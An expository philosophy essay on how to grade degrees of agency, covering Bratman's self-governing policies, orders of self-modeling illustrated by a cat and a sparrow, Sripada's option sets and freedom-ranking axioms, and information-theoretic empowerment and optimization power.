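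A policy is a general plan for circumstances that recur. A self-governing policy is about deliberation itself and settles how much weight to give some consideration. For example, someone might have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge. According to a review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of Bratman's essays from 2000 to 2005, the authority of such policies comes from what they do over time.

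The adult who means to move abroad within a year might adopt a policy in March of ignoring her wish for a new car until she has left. When she walks past a showroom in June, the policy connects her with the woman who adopted it and with the one who will board the plane. On theories of personal identity in the tradition of John Locke, such connections help make her one person over the whole period. The wish for a car may also last from March to June, but it can do so without referring to any earlier or later self. So when the policy overrules the wish, Bratman has a reason to say that she overrules it, and he does not need a further policy to endorse the first one.

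Bratman's account still has layers. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, places him in the hierarchical tradition because his policies are higher-order attitudes. But a policy gets its standing from how much of a person's life it organizes, not from its level in the hierarchy. A policy about which policies to adopt would add something only if it organized more of the person's conduct, and it might well organize less.

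In the more recent version of the theory, self-governance over time comes in degrees. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who cannot compare the two values. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. He governs himself at each moment, because each decision expresses something he values, but the switch makes him less self-governing over time. A law student who moves from criminal law to tort law still keeps her overall plan of getting a degree, so some continuity survives. If she has learned something that gives her conclusive reason to switch, sticking with criminal law would be stubborn. The extent of self-governance over time differs between these cases, though neither person has gained or lost an order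 of desire.

The reviewer of *Structures of Agency* finds a gap in what a reflexive layer can do. A policy against treating my desire for revenge as a reason should block the thought "I want revenge, so I will do this." It is less clear that it blocks the thought "Revenge is justified, so I will do this", which doesn't mention the desire. If it doesn't, the policy leaves some vengeful reasoning untouched, and adding another layer of reflection would not help. The obvious remedy is a policy about revenge itself, which is a policy about the world.

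Another worry is that a policy can organize a person's whole life and still be alien to them. Watson describes people who shrink from divorce only because of their upbringing and see no justification for staying married. Such an aversion could become a lifelong policy. Bratman would then have to explain why the policy doesn't represent where they stand, and continuity over time can't be the whole explanation.

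### A cat, a sparrow and the orders of self

Desires about desires are one kind of reflexive layer. A system can also model itself and how others model it. *Why is anything conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) describes a sequence of such models, and its 2026 version adds formal results about them. One of the paper's examples is a cat that hides from its prey. This cat and a sparrow can illustrate the whole sequence.

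Suppose that the grass moves while the cat is creeping forward. The cat needs to know whether it moved the grass or something else did. An organism with a first-order self can tell the effects of its own acts from similar events that it merely observes. Biologists call this reafference. In simplified form, let

obs = {grass moves} and int = {grass moves, my paw pushed}.

The first set describes what the cat observes, and the second describes the same event when the cat has caused it. The second differs from the first by int − obs = {my paw pushed}. Bennett and colleagues build the first-order self from differences of this kind. They favour the least specific label that still separates acts from observations, because the cat needs a label that covers all its own acts.

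A first-order self makes a visible difference to behavior. To navigate, a housefly must tell its own movement from that of its surroundings. The roundworm *C. elegans* can learn, but Bennett and colleagues think it lacks a first-order self. When it starves, it moves about more, at random, whereas a bee or an ant can find its way back to food it discovered earlier.

A second-order self is a prediction of how someone else predicts oneself. For example, a cat stays hidden from a sparrow because it expects that a sparrow that sees it will expect an attack and fly off. Bennett and colleagues call the cat a and the sparrow b, and write the cat's model of the sparrow as cᵇ and the part representing how the sparrow models the cat as cᵇᵃ. (They add a subscript a to show that both models are the cat's.) They think it likely that cats and dogs have second-order selves, but hiding is weak evidence, because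 a cat could have learned that stalking from cover works. Their stronger example is a raven that, when it knows another raven is watching, pretends to hide food in one place and then moves it, unobserved, to another.

At the third order the model becomes cᵇᵃᵇᵃ, the cat's prediction of the sparrow's prediction of the cat's prediction of the sparrow's prediction of the cat. For example, a wary sparrow might distrust a cat that looks idle, because it suspects the cat knows it looks idle. A cat with a third-order self would foresee this suspicion and might doze in full view for several afternoons, until the sparrow stopped expecting it to pounce.

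Bennett and colleagues attribute third-order selves to humans and, tentatively, to Australian magpies, but not to cats. On their account, an agent with a third-order self can treat what it does now as evidence about what it will do later, and can deliberately limit its future choices so that others will trust it. For example, if a cat fastened a bell round its neck, it would permanently give up ambushes, so a sparrow could trust it enough to feed beside it.

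They stop at this order because it allows a self to extend across time as a stable narrative, though they see no limit in principle. A further order appears only if the organism can draw the necessary distinctions and doing so helps it survive or reproduce.

The numbering depends on which predictions are counted. The cat's prediction of how the sparrow thinks the cat sees the sparrow, cᵇᵃᵇ, lies between cᵇᵃ and cᵇᵃᵇᵃ. It gets no number because it ends with the sparrow and so is not a model of the cat's self. Counting every nested prediction would put the third-order self at the fourth level.

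More importantly, the sequence is part of a theory of consciousness. Bennett and colleagues hold that subjective experience begins with the first-order self, and that information becomes available for reasoning and report with the second-order self. They also say that an organism with a first-order self might be said to have intent, but this suggests at most a threshold for intentional agency. It does not show that the cat has more agency than the fly. Treating the orders as degrees of agency needs a separate argument.

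Ranking agents by their layers of reflection is difficult partly because layers of self-modeling and layers of desire can vary independently. A confidence trickster may predict exactly what his victim thinks he thinks, yet never care which of his own desires moves him. He would have a third-order self but no second-order volitions, which would make him what Frankfurt calls a wanton. A hermit who fights his temptations every day has second-order volitions but little use for an audience model. Neither man clearly has more layers, since there are two kinds to count.

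### When another layer makes a difference

Bennett and colleagues describe two tasks that help show what a new layer contributes. In one, a speaker has to send a single bit, 0 or 1, to a listener who either reads it literally or flips it. If the two are equally likely and the speaker has no evidence about which applies, the speaker succeeds half the time. But if the speaker first sends a test bit and sees whether the listener flips it, the speaker can flip the real bit when needed and always succeed. This knowledge of how the listener interprets the speaker is the smallest possible second-order self.

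In noisier simulations of the same problem, a speaker that did not test the listener stayed near chance, while one that sent two test signals succeeded about 93% of the time. A speaker that knew the listener's rule from the start succeeded about 96% of the time when the rule stayed fixed. Two tests therefore achieved about 43 of the possible 46 percentage points of improvement over chance, and any number of further selves could add only about three more.

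The other task is a game of trust, where a second-order self is not enough. Even an agent that models its audience perfectly cannot win trust with a promise, because it can still exploit anyone who believes it. If it can give up some payoff once to publicly and permanently remove its option to exploit, the others have reason to trust it. In one set of simulated games, such binding moves produced trust about 95% of the time by a horizon of five.

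So returns do not always diminish. In the signalling task they nearly vanish after the second order, but in the trust game the second order achieves nothing by itself. However, the successful agent in the trust game differs from the unsuccessful one in having both a third-order self and a binding move. A company that posts a large deposit because the law requires it might win the same trust without any model of itself as others see it. To show that the third-order self matters, one would have to compare agents with and without it when all of them can make the binding move. The self may matter because it lets an agent discover or invent such moves.

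Extra layers can also do harm. Suppose the cat can approach from the left or right of a hedge, and the sparrow can watch only one side. The cat usually comes from the left, and this sparrow knows that and watches the left.

| What the cat expects | Side it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it follows its habit | Left | The sparrow escapes |
| The sparrow will watch the usual side | Right | The cat catches it |
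| The sparrow will expect the switch to the right | Left | The sparrow escapes |
| The sparrow will expect the switch back to the left | Right | The cat catches it |

Four depths of prediction produce only two behaviours. The cat does best when it thinks one step further than the sparrow, but if it thinks two steps further, it fails to catch the sparrow. A cat that chose at random would succeed half the time against any sparrow that could not predict its choice, however deeply either could reason.

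The same test applies to desires. A layer can change what an agent does only if it can oppose the layer below. An endless series of confirming desires fails this test, as does a neuron that repeats the signal from the one before it. A third-order desire can pass. For example, a woman raised to believe that rest is laziness may want her desire to work to override her desire to rest every evening. If she later comes to want to be free of that demand, she opposes her own second-order volition, and she may see a therapist or book a holiday as a result. It is hard to think of a fourth-order desire that would do as much for her and would not just be doubt about whether to change. In humans, then, each further order of desire probably adds much less agency after the second or third. This may be due to human attention and fatigue. A system that used each layer to improve how it plans, including how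 it plans to plan better, might gain more from further layers.

The willing addict and the wanton addict are the hardest case for anyone who thinks that layers matter only through what they enable. Both men take the drug every day. The willing addict's extra layer, his second-order volition, would affect what he does only if his craving faded, because he would then try to revive it. Suppose that the craving can never fade. The volition now makes no difference to anything he will ever do about the drug, yet many people would still feel that taking it is more his own act than it is the wanton's. If they are right, one layer of reflection can matter in itself. But this intuition doesn't extend to further layers, since it is difficult to see what the willing addict would gain from a third-order desire that approves of his approval.

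## The view that agency grows with the options a system can construct

The philosopher Chandra Sripada (2016) argues that people are freer than simple animals because they can think of more options, and more varied ones. His subject is free will, but most of his argument is about how creatures make decisions, so it can also support a graded account of agency.

Sripada separates the question of whether free will exists from the question of what makes humans freer than other animals. He thinks compatibilists, who hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true, have plausibly explained how free will can exist but have said little about why humans have more of it.

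### Construction and selection

Sripada divides a decision into two parts. Constructive processes build an option set, made up of the candidate actions the agent mentally represents and the outcomes it expects from them. Selective processes then give each option a weight, and the agent carries out the one with the greatest weight.

Compatibilists have concentrated on selection. Roughly, they hold that someone acts freely if she would have done something else had she evaluated her options differently. An addict with an irresistible craving fails this condition, because he would take the drug whatever weight he gave to refraining. But a rabbit in a patch of clover meets it, because it can weigh staying against moving on and would have moved on if the clover had been sparser. If meeting this condition were all there is to freedom, the rabbit would be as free as a person.

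Sripada contrasts a rat with a college student. The rat reaches a fork in a maze it has explored before. It represents two actions, going left and going right, expects food on the right, and goes right. The student is deciding how to spend spring break. She could join her friends in Tampa, go home to her family, or stay in the dormitory and study biochemistry, which would help her get into medical school. But she isn't sure she wants to be a doctor, and painting is the only thing she has ever been passionate about, so perhaps she should spend the week in the studio. She could also work extra hours in the cafeteria, because her tuition bill is coming due. Both the rat and the student do what they evaluate most highly, but they differ in the options they have to choose from.

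### Where larger option sets come from

Sripada attributes the size of human option sets to five factors: hierarchical planning, a long time horizon, creativity, technology, and the ability to represent one's own mental states. He doesn't claim that only humans have them, since primates, cetaceans and certain songbirds probably have some of them, or their precursors, in a less elaborate form.

Hierarchical planning is the ability to assemble actions into units that each achieve a subgoal, and to reorder, join and nest those units. Suppose a creature has 10 basic actions, such as running, pushing and grasping, and that a plan is a sequence of 20 of them. Any of the 10 actions can go in each of the 20 places, so the number of possible plans is

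10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10²⁰,

or a hundred million trillion. A creature that can perform only one action at a time has 10 options, and one that can string two together has 100.

However, Sripada defines the option set as the options an agent actually represents, and these number far fewer than 10²⁰. A creature that had considered one plan per second since the Big Bang would have got through less than half a percent of that number, and most of the plans would have been useless. In *Option generation in decision making*, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) review earlier studies and note that people who try to list solutions to a practical problem usually produce relatively few. Sripada accepts that people who make no effort to think of options have less latitude, his term for what an agent gains as its option set grows. This may be right about freedom on a particular occasion, but a tired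 student who can think of only two things to do with her evening is not as limited an agent as the rat. For comparing kinds of agent, what a system could construct seems to matter more than what it has constructed on a given occasion.

Long plans are useful only to a creature that can look far ahead. Sripada cites studies that put the time horizon of other animals between a few minutes and a day, while humans can think about events decades or even millennia away. Creativity adds options that nobody had thought of, such as Odysseus's plan for getting inside Troy. Technology adds options indirectly, by changing what people can do with the things around them. Someone who knows the right techniques can use a pile of wood to make a fire, a hut or a spear, but the wood adds to her options only if she notices these uses.

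Sripada's theory connects layers of self-reference with the range of futures an agent can select among, because the ability to represent one's own mental states is a reflexive layer that adds options. Imagine two smokers who have the same desires, habits and principles, but only one of them can represent these states. The other can act on his craving or on some competing desire, but he can't plan to get rid of the craving, because he doesn't see it as something that could be different. The smoker who can represent her craving can keep it, resist it or change it, and the same is true of her other desires. If she can treat each desire independently, she has 3ⁿ combinations for n desires, which is 243 for five desires and 59,049 for ten. The other smoker has only one, which is to leave all his desires as they are.

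So a reflexive layer only has to make new futures available to add agency, and doesn't need the special authority that Frankfurt wanted from higher-order desires. This also helps explain why further layers tend to add less. A smoker who can represent her attitude toward her craving can also keep, resist or change that attitude, which seems to triple her options again, but many of the new combinations lead to futures she could already reach. For example, resisting her own resistance to the craving amounts to giving in to it, which was already an option.

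### Three axioms that lead to counting

Sripada himself raises an objection to measuring agency by the number of options alone. Suppose a hospital patient can move only her little finger, by 1 mm, 2 mm and so on up to 20 mm. She has 20 options, while the student has five. Sripada agrees that adding countless useless finger movements to an option set doesn't make anyone freer.

But it is surprisingly hard to avoid measuring freedom by counting options. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three plausible axioms for comparing finite sets of options. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

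1. Two sets that each contain a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers any choice: {x} ~ {y}.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone: {x, y} ≻ {x}.
3. Adding the same new option z to two sets doesn't change how they rank: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one where A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

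To see why, suppose two sets differ only in that one contains x where the other contains y. By the first axiom, {x} ~ {y}, and the third axiom lets us add the shared options one at a time without breaking the tie. Repeated swaps of this kind can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size tie. By the second axiom, {x, y} ≻ {x}. The third axiom preserves this ranking when we add the same options to both sides, so an extra option always means more freedom, whatever it is.

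Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, repeats an example that Pattanaik and Xu gave against their own rule. A person who can travel only by train and a person who can travel only by blue car have equal freedom, since neither has a choice. If both can also travel by red car, the third axiom implies that their freedom is still equal, but a choice between a train and a red car is surely bigger than one between a blue car and a red car. Pattanaik and Xu regarded their theorem as a kind of impossibility result, which shows that at least one of the axioms must be rejected.

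### Diversity of options

Sripada answers the finger movements by arguing that the size of an option set depends on the number and diversity of ways it lets an agent express what she cares about. Caring is more than desiring, since it involves a lasting commitment to something for its own sake. An action can express a person's self even if it serves only one of her cares and sets back the others. His example is an ambitious scientist who spends a month ice climbing in Chile, which does nothing for his career but expresses a passion he has had since boyhood.

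To explain diversity, Sripada imagines a space with one axis for each of the agent's cares. An option's position on an axis shows whether it satisfies that care, hinders it or does neither. Two options differ more when they are further apart in this space. Sartre's young man, for example, cares about his country, adventure, his mother and his own safety. If we write +1 for satisfying a care and −1 for hindering it, his options might look like this:

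| Option | Country | Adventure | Mother | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the Free French | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay at home | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The options differ by 2 on each of the four axes, so the distance between them is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4, the greatest possible. Sripada contrasts this with a cancer patient who must choose between chemotherapy and radiation. The two treatments offer him similar chances and similarly horrible side effects, and the hospitals are equally good and equally far away. The treatments work very differently inside his cells, but they are much the same in everything he cares about, so the distance between them is close to zero. The patient's finger movements would also be close together.

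Economists have also tried to include diversity. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed dividing options into groups whose members are all similar to one another and then, roughly, counting the groups (Ryan 2012, *Freedom of Opportunity*). A red car and a blue car would then count as one option. But the result depends on what counts as similar. If finger movements are similar when they differ by no more than 5 mm, the patient's 20 movements form four groups (1–6, 7–12, 13–18 and 19–20 mm). If the limit is 20 mm, they form only one. Van Hees points out that the method also ignores how different dissimilar things are. A choice between a blue train and a red bus counts the same as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

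Using distances, as Sripada does, avoids that problem but creates others. Van Hees replaces the third axiom with one that takes distance into account. If two sets offer equal freedom, a new option should add more to the set that it is further from. If one set already offers more freedom, it should stay ahead as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. Now measure the distance from an option to a set by the distance to the set's nearest member, and consider holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks:

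1. {1} ~ {4}, because neither offers a choice.
2. Add the three-week holiday to both. It is two weeks away from 1 and one week away from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
3. Add the two-week holiday to both. It is one week away from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
4. Now start again from {1} ~ {4}, but add the two-week holiday first. It is further from 4, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week away from each of these sets, so adding it gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

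The last two steps contradict each other. Van Hees finds further contradictions, some under somewhat different axioms, when he uses the distance to the furthest member, the average distance or the sum of the distances. He notes that other economists have found consistent measures of diversity by starting from weaker assumptions. But Sripada gives no formula for combining the number of options with their diversity, and anyone who wants one will have to give up some requirement that looks obvious.

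### Whether cares belong in the measure

Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom instead. Someone who may only walk home and someone who may only hop home on one leg have one option each, but he thought it absurd to call them equally free, because people would much rather walk. On this view, a measure of freedom must account for preferences. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested using the preferences a reasonable person might have in the agent's position. An option would then add freedom only if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything else available.

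This suggestion conflicts with the first axiom. Suppose that every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} leaves freedom unchanged, so {walk, hop} ~ {walk}. Therefore {walk} ≻ {hop}, although neither set offers a choice.

Van Hees thinks preferences affect how valuable freedom is but not how much of it there is. Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, similarly argues that better options make freedom more valuable without increasing its amount. Applying this distinction to agency raises a problem for Sripada's account, which weights options by what the agent cares about. On that account, an agent can gain latitude by acquiring new cares while its ability to make plans stays the same.

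Sripada holds that the possible expressions of a self correspond to the non-empty subsets of its cares. He imagines a yogi who cares only about meditation, not even about eating or staying alive. The yogi's option set can contain only one option that expresses his self, so he has very little latitude. Sripada accepts this consequence and thinks that on reflection we would agree that the yogi lacks some freedom. By this count, a mathematician who cares only about proving a particular conjecture also has just one such option, even if she plans thirty years ahead, invents new methods and trains students to work on parts of the problem. Her neighbour, who has an ordinary imagination but ten cares, has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023. He may well be freer than the mathematician, but he doesn't seem to be more of an agent, at least in the broad sense.

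Latitude also can't compare systems that don't care about anything in Sripada's sense. A thermostat and a bacterium would both have none. One could fix this by counting the different ends a system could serve if it had them, which would separate its power to construct options from the richness of its values. The mathematician would then do well, because her skill at planning would serve many other ends too. But someone would have to decide which ends to count, as Jones and Sugden have to decide which preferences are reasonable.

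Ian Carter, whose work Côté discusses, weights actions by how much space and time their foreseeable consequences cover, without mentioning values. A one-millimetre finger movement then counts for little compared with a clap that starts an avalanche. This solves the problem of the hospital patient, but it also implies that someone who could choose which of a hundred uninhabited hillsides to bury in snow would have enormous freedom, even if the choice made no difference to her or anyone else. So weighting by physical extent doesn't reliably exclude trivial options.

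### Large option sets and poor choices

Sripada describes two creatures to show that constructing options matters to freedom in a way that selecting among them doesn't. Creature A builds only a few simple options but evaluates them very accurately. Creature B builds a vast and varied set of options but makes mistakes, for instance because it is too easily tempted by short-term gains. He concludes that A is more rational and B is freer. Freedom requires selection to work at least minimally well, but he thinks that improving selection beyond that makes an agent more rational rather than freer.

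Nahmias, in *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, agrees that philosophers have neglected the ability to imagine options and that free will comes in degrees. But he counts selecting better among those options as part of free will, along with abilities such as controlling one's attention and having the willpower to carry out a decision. His view seems to suit agency better, because steering toward an end depends on which option the system picks.

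How much a system gains from having more options depends on how well it chooses among them. Suppose each option has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Creature A has three options and always picks the best, averaging 0.75. Creature B has 1,000 options. If it always picked the best, it would average about 0.999, but if it picked at random, it would average 0.5, no better than if it had a single option. To match A, it would have to pick the best option about half the time if it picked at random otherwise.

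People face a version of this problem. Del Missier and colleagues gave 141 students six minutes each to list solutions to a parking shortage, a charity's lack of funds and high energy use at home. Students who listed more options tended to have a better best option, but their options were worse on average. A longer list therefore helps someone who can recognize its best option and hurts someone who picks at random. Del Missier and colleagues also describe a study of handball players under heavy time pressure, in which those who thought of more options made poorer choices.

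Even an agent that knows which option is best may be unable to carry it out. In *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom*, Côté (2020) argues that options can be available to a greater or lesser degree, and that weak willpower makes some of them harder to pursue. For example, a smoker might represent three options: smoking, cutting down and quitting. If we gave these availabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, she would have 1.6 options rather than 3. This correction affects reflexive options most, because changing one's own desires is often much harder than thinking of doing so.

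It is also unclear whether an option counts if it exists only in the mind or only in the world. Pattanaik and Xu rank the alternatives that are really open to a person. *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues instead that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible. This explains how people can choose from a manageable number of options, and how a painter can choose to make something that doesn't exist yet. But suppose that one prisoner doesn't know his cell door is unlocked, while another, whose door is locked, wrongly believes he can pick the lock. If only representations count, the second prisoner has the option of leaving and the first doesn't. Sripada can avoid part of this result because he also describes freedom in terms of the self-expressive actions an agent can perform, which would exclude the second prisoner's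 escape. But the size of an option set would then depend partly on the lock, not only on the agent's ability to construct options.

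## The view that agency is measured by the futures a system can bring about

Sripada's option sets leave out any future that the agent doesn't represent, such as an escape through a cell door that a prisoner doesn't know is unlocked. We could instead grade agents by how many different futures their actions could produce, whatever the agents believe about them. The best-developed measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) define in *Empowerment* as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's actuation channel. This is roughly how much information the agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor states.

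Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose goal for situations in which nobody has supplied a particular one. They weren't trying to measure agency. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared.

Empowerment is still a natural candidate for a scale of agency. It applies to anything with actions and sensors, so in principle it puts a bacterium and a human on the same scale. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a version of it to test for agency directly, on the view that agency consists more in reliably making a difference to the outside world than in having goals or intentions.

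### From actions to bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among eight equally likely outcomes has three, because 2³ = 8. The mutual information between a system's action A and a later sensor reading S is the amount by which learning the action reduces our uncertainty about the reading:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the reading would be the same whatever the system did, the mutual information is zero.

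Mutual information also depends on how often the system performs each action. A system that always did the same thing would convey nothing, even if it had a thousand alternatives. Empowerment is therefore the largest value that any distribution of actions could achieve:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, and use it to work out how fast a noisy telephone line can carry messages reliably. Here the channel runs from the system's actions, through the world, to its sensors. The link has to be causal, so we have to vary the actions and see how the sensor readings change, not just observe that the two are correlated.

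A thermostat can turn a heater on or off, and later reads either "too cold" or "warm enough". If the heater determines which reading comes next, the thermostat has one bit of empowerment. If an open window keeps the room too cold whether the heater is on or off, the thermostat has none.

The bacterium is a harder case because one of its two actions, tumbling, has a random result. Suppose there are only four headings, all equally likely after a tumble, and the bacterium can sense its heading, which is a generous assumption. A quarter of the time, a tumble leaves it with the same heading as if it had kept running. The capacity of the channel from action to heading is about 0.56 bits. Over a single step, this simplified bacterium therefore has less empowerment than the thermostat, although nearly everyone who grades agents would rank it higher. More steps and richer sensors might reverse the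 order, but empowerment doesn't automatically reproduce the ranking we started with.

Without noise, each action has exactly one result, so H(S | A) = 0, and Salge and colleagues show that empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the system can reach. For example, an agent on a large square grid might sense only its own position and, at each step, move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. It can end on any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. There are 5³ = 125 sequences of three actions, but many lead to the same cell, since going north and then south has the same result as staying put twice.

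The same agent could instead be in the middle of a long corridor one cell wide, or at the corridor's closed end. Moving into a wall has no effect.

| Position | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Corridor | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits |
| Dead end | 2 cells, 1.00 bit | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits |

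The agent is the same in every row. Its empowerment more than doubles when it moves from the dead end to the open grid, so empowerment is a property of an agent in a particular place. Comparing two kinds of agent therefore requires an average over the places where each is likely to be. In a 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst position to 5.52 bits (46 cells) in the best.

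Taking the maximum over all distributions of actions matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2010) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chose uniformly at random, it would almost always end up in the first state, and the mutual information would be between 0.05 and 0.06 nats (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). But the agent can reach two different states. The mutual information is highest when the last action has half the probability, and this maximum, the capacity, is log 2, which is about 0.69 nats or exactly one bit.

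Empowerment therefore avoids a problem with counting layers, where replacing one neuron in a relay with two was enough to add a level. An agent given another 900 buttons that do what the first 99 do still has one bit. But empowerment doesn't avoid the problem of the hospital patient who can move only her finger. If she can feel 20 different positions, she has log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, while a student choosing among five plans for spring break has log₂ 5 = 2.32. The student would score higher than the patient once we counted everything the student could do in a week, but only because her body can do more, not because her plans matter more to her.

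### Potential influence and actual selection

Suppose two agents with identical bodies start on the same cell of the open grid. One is a planner that picks a destination and always reaches it. The other chooses its moves by rolling dice. Both can reach 25 cells in three steps, so both have 4.64 bits of empowerment.

The most serious objection to using empowerment as a measure of agency is that it ignores how a system actually chooses its actions. This follows from the definition, which takes the maximum over every way of choosing them. As Jung and colleagues explain, the calculation is based on the agent's embodiment, before anyone has specified a controller. A car has the same empowerment with a careful driver as with one who turns the wheel at random. People with locked-in syndrome have very little empowerment however well they think and plan, so anyone who uses this measure has to agree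 with Dung that their agency is diminished.

One reply is that good control can increase empowerment by making actions more reliable. Tsiokos simulated an agent moving around a ring at three skill levels, which set how often its moves went wrong. Its median empowerment over two steps rose with skill, from 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then 1.34. Feedback can also help, because an agent that can adjust its actions to what it senses may reach more outcomes than one that fixes the whole sequence in advance. But these gains concern how well the system can carry out an action, not whether it picks a suitable one, so an archer who can hit any tree in an orchard gets the top score even if she chooses the tree at random.

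Pursuing a goal uses very little of the channel. To convey the full 4.64 bits, an agent on the grid would have to end on all 25 cells equally often, and an agent with a destination would not do that. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that if a person always pursues a given goal in the same way, her actions produce no further information once we know her goal. The paper concludes that maximizing the information one's actions carry and pursuing a goal are opposite activities, because the first requires randomness and the second tends to eliminate it.

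To measure selection, we need to know which outcome occurred and how the system ranks it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes such a measure. List the possible outcomes in the order in which the system prefers them, and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

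This score measures how unlikely a random draw is to do as well. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which scores log₂ (8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits. With infinitely many outcomes, we need probabilities instead of counts.

On the grid, the planner achieves the best of 25 outcomes and scores log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. Suppose the other agent is equally likely to end on each cell, although choosing each move at random would favour cells near the start. Its average score is the mean of log₂ (25 ÷ k) for k from 1 to 25, which is about 1.3 bits. The average is above zero because a lucky outcome scores as much as a planned one. On average, the random agent lands on the best cell once in 25 attempts and scores 4.64 bits, the same as the planner, so we need repeated trials to tell them apart.

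| Agent, over three steps | Empowerment | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Planner on the open grid | 4.64 bits | 4.64 bits |
| Random agent on the open grid | 4.64 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Planner in the dead end | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Random agent in the dead end | 2.00 bits | 0.85 bits |

The random agent on the open grid has more empowerment than the planner in the dead end but less optimization power. In these examples, an agent's empowerment also equals the most optimization power it could have, because the possible outcomes are exactly the cells it can reach.

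That relation doesn't hold in the case with 100 buttons. Suppose the agent prefers the state that only the last button leads to, and presses that button. Pressing a button at random would do as well with probability 1 in 100, so the agent scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits of optimization power, but its empowerment is only one bit. Adding 900 useless buttons would raise its optimization power to almost 10 bits. This increase seems right if the agent has to discover which button works, since finding one in a thousand takes more skill than finding one in a hundred, but wrong if that button is labeled.

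### What optimization power leaves out

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay soon produced cases where the number of bits doesn't match anything we would call ability. In one, from a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve things that Einstein can't, so his optimization power goes up. Another commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next toss. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast structure around the Sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

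Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, so he doesn't equate it with raw optimization power. The village idiot may not be much of an objection for agency in the broad sense, since somebody with a fortune can steer more of what happens, and it isn't obvious that this should leave his agency unchanged. The coin case is more awkward because it shows that the score depends on how finely the system's preferences divide the outcomes. A system with simple wants can therefore never score highly, no matter how hard those wants are to satisfy.

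Choosing what to compare the outcome with causes more trouble. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first button counts as a very large amount of optimization, but it is no harder than pressing the second. If we instead compare the outcome with what would happen if the agent pressed a button at random, the press scores one bit. But then we have to say what an agent would do by default in every other case. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the commenter suspects that working out the right default is most of the problem of measuring optimization.

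We also need to know what the system prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses is the best possible outcome for somebody who wanted exactly that sequence, so the coin would score 30 bits by that person's preferences. Yudkowsky replies that we should attribute preferences to a system only when this shortens our overall description of what happens. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing to the description. This rule is sensible, though he accepts that how it applies depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict our behaviour from the workings of our brains, and might not need to regard us as optimizing anything.

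The great advantage of empowerment is that we can calculate how many states a bacterium can reach without knowing what it wants. But empowerment can't distinguish a bacterium that swims toward food from one that swims away from it. A measure of selection can, but only after somebody has decided which outcome the bacterium prefers.

### Sensors, horizons and budgets

The number of distinguishable states depends on what the system can sense. Suppose an agent in a corridor stands just to the left of a box that it can push. In two steps it can reach five positions, which gives it log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits if it senses only where it is. If it can also see the box, it can distinguish a sixth outcome, in which it steps right and then back, leaving the box one cell further along. It then has log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, even though its actions have the same effects on the world in both cases.

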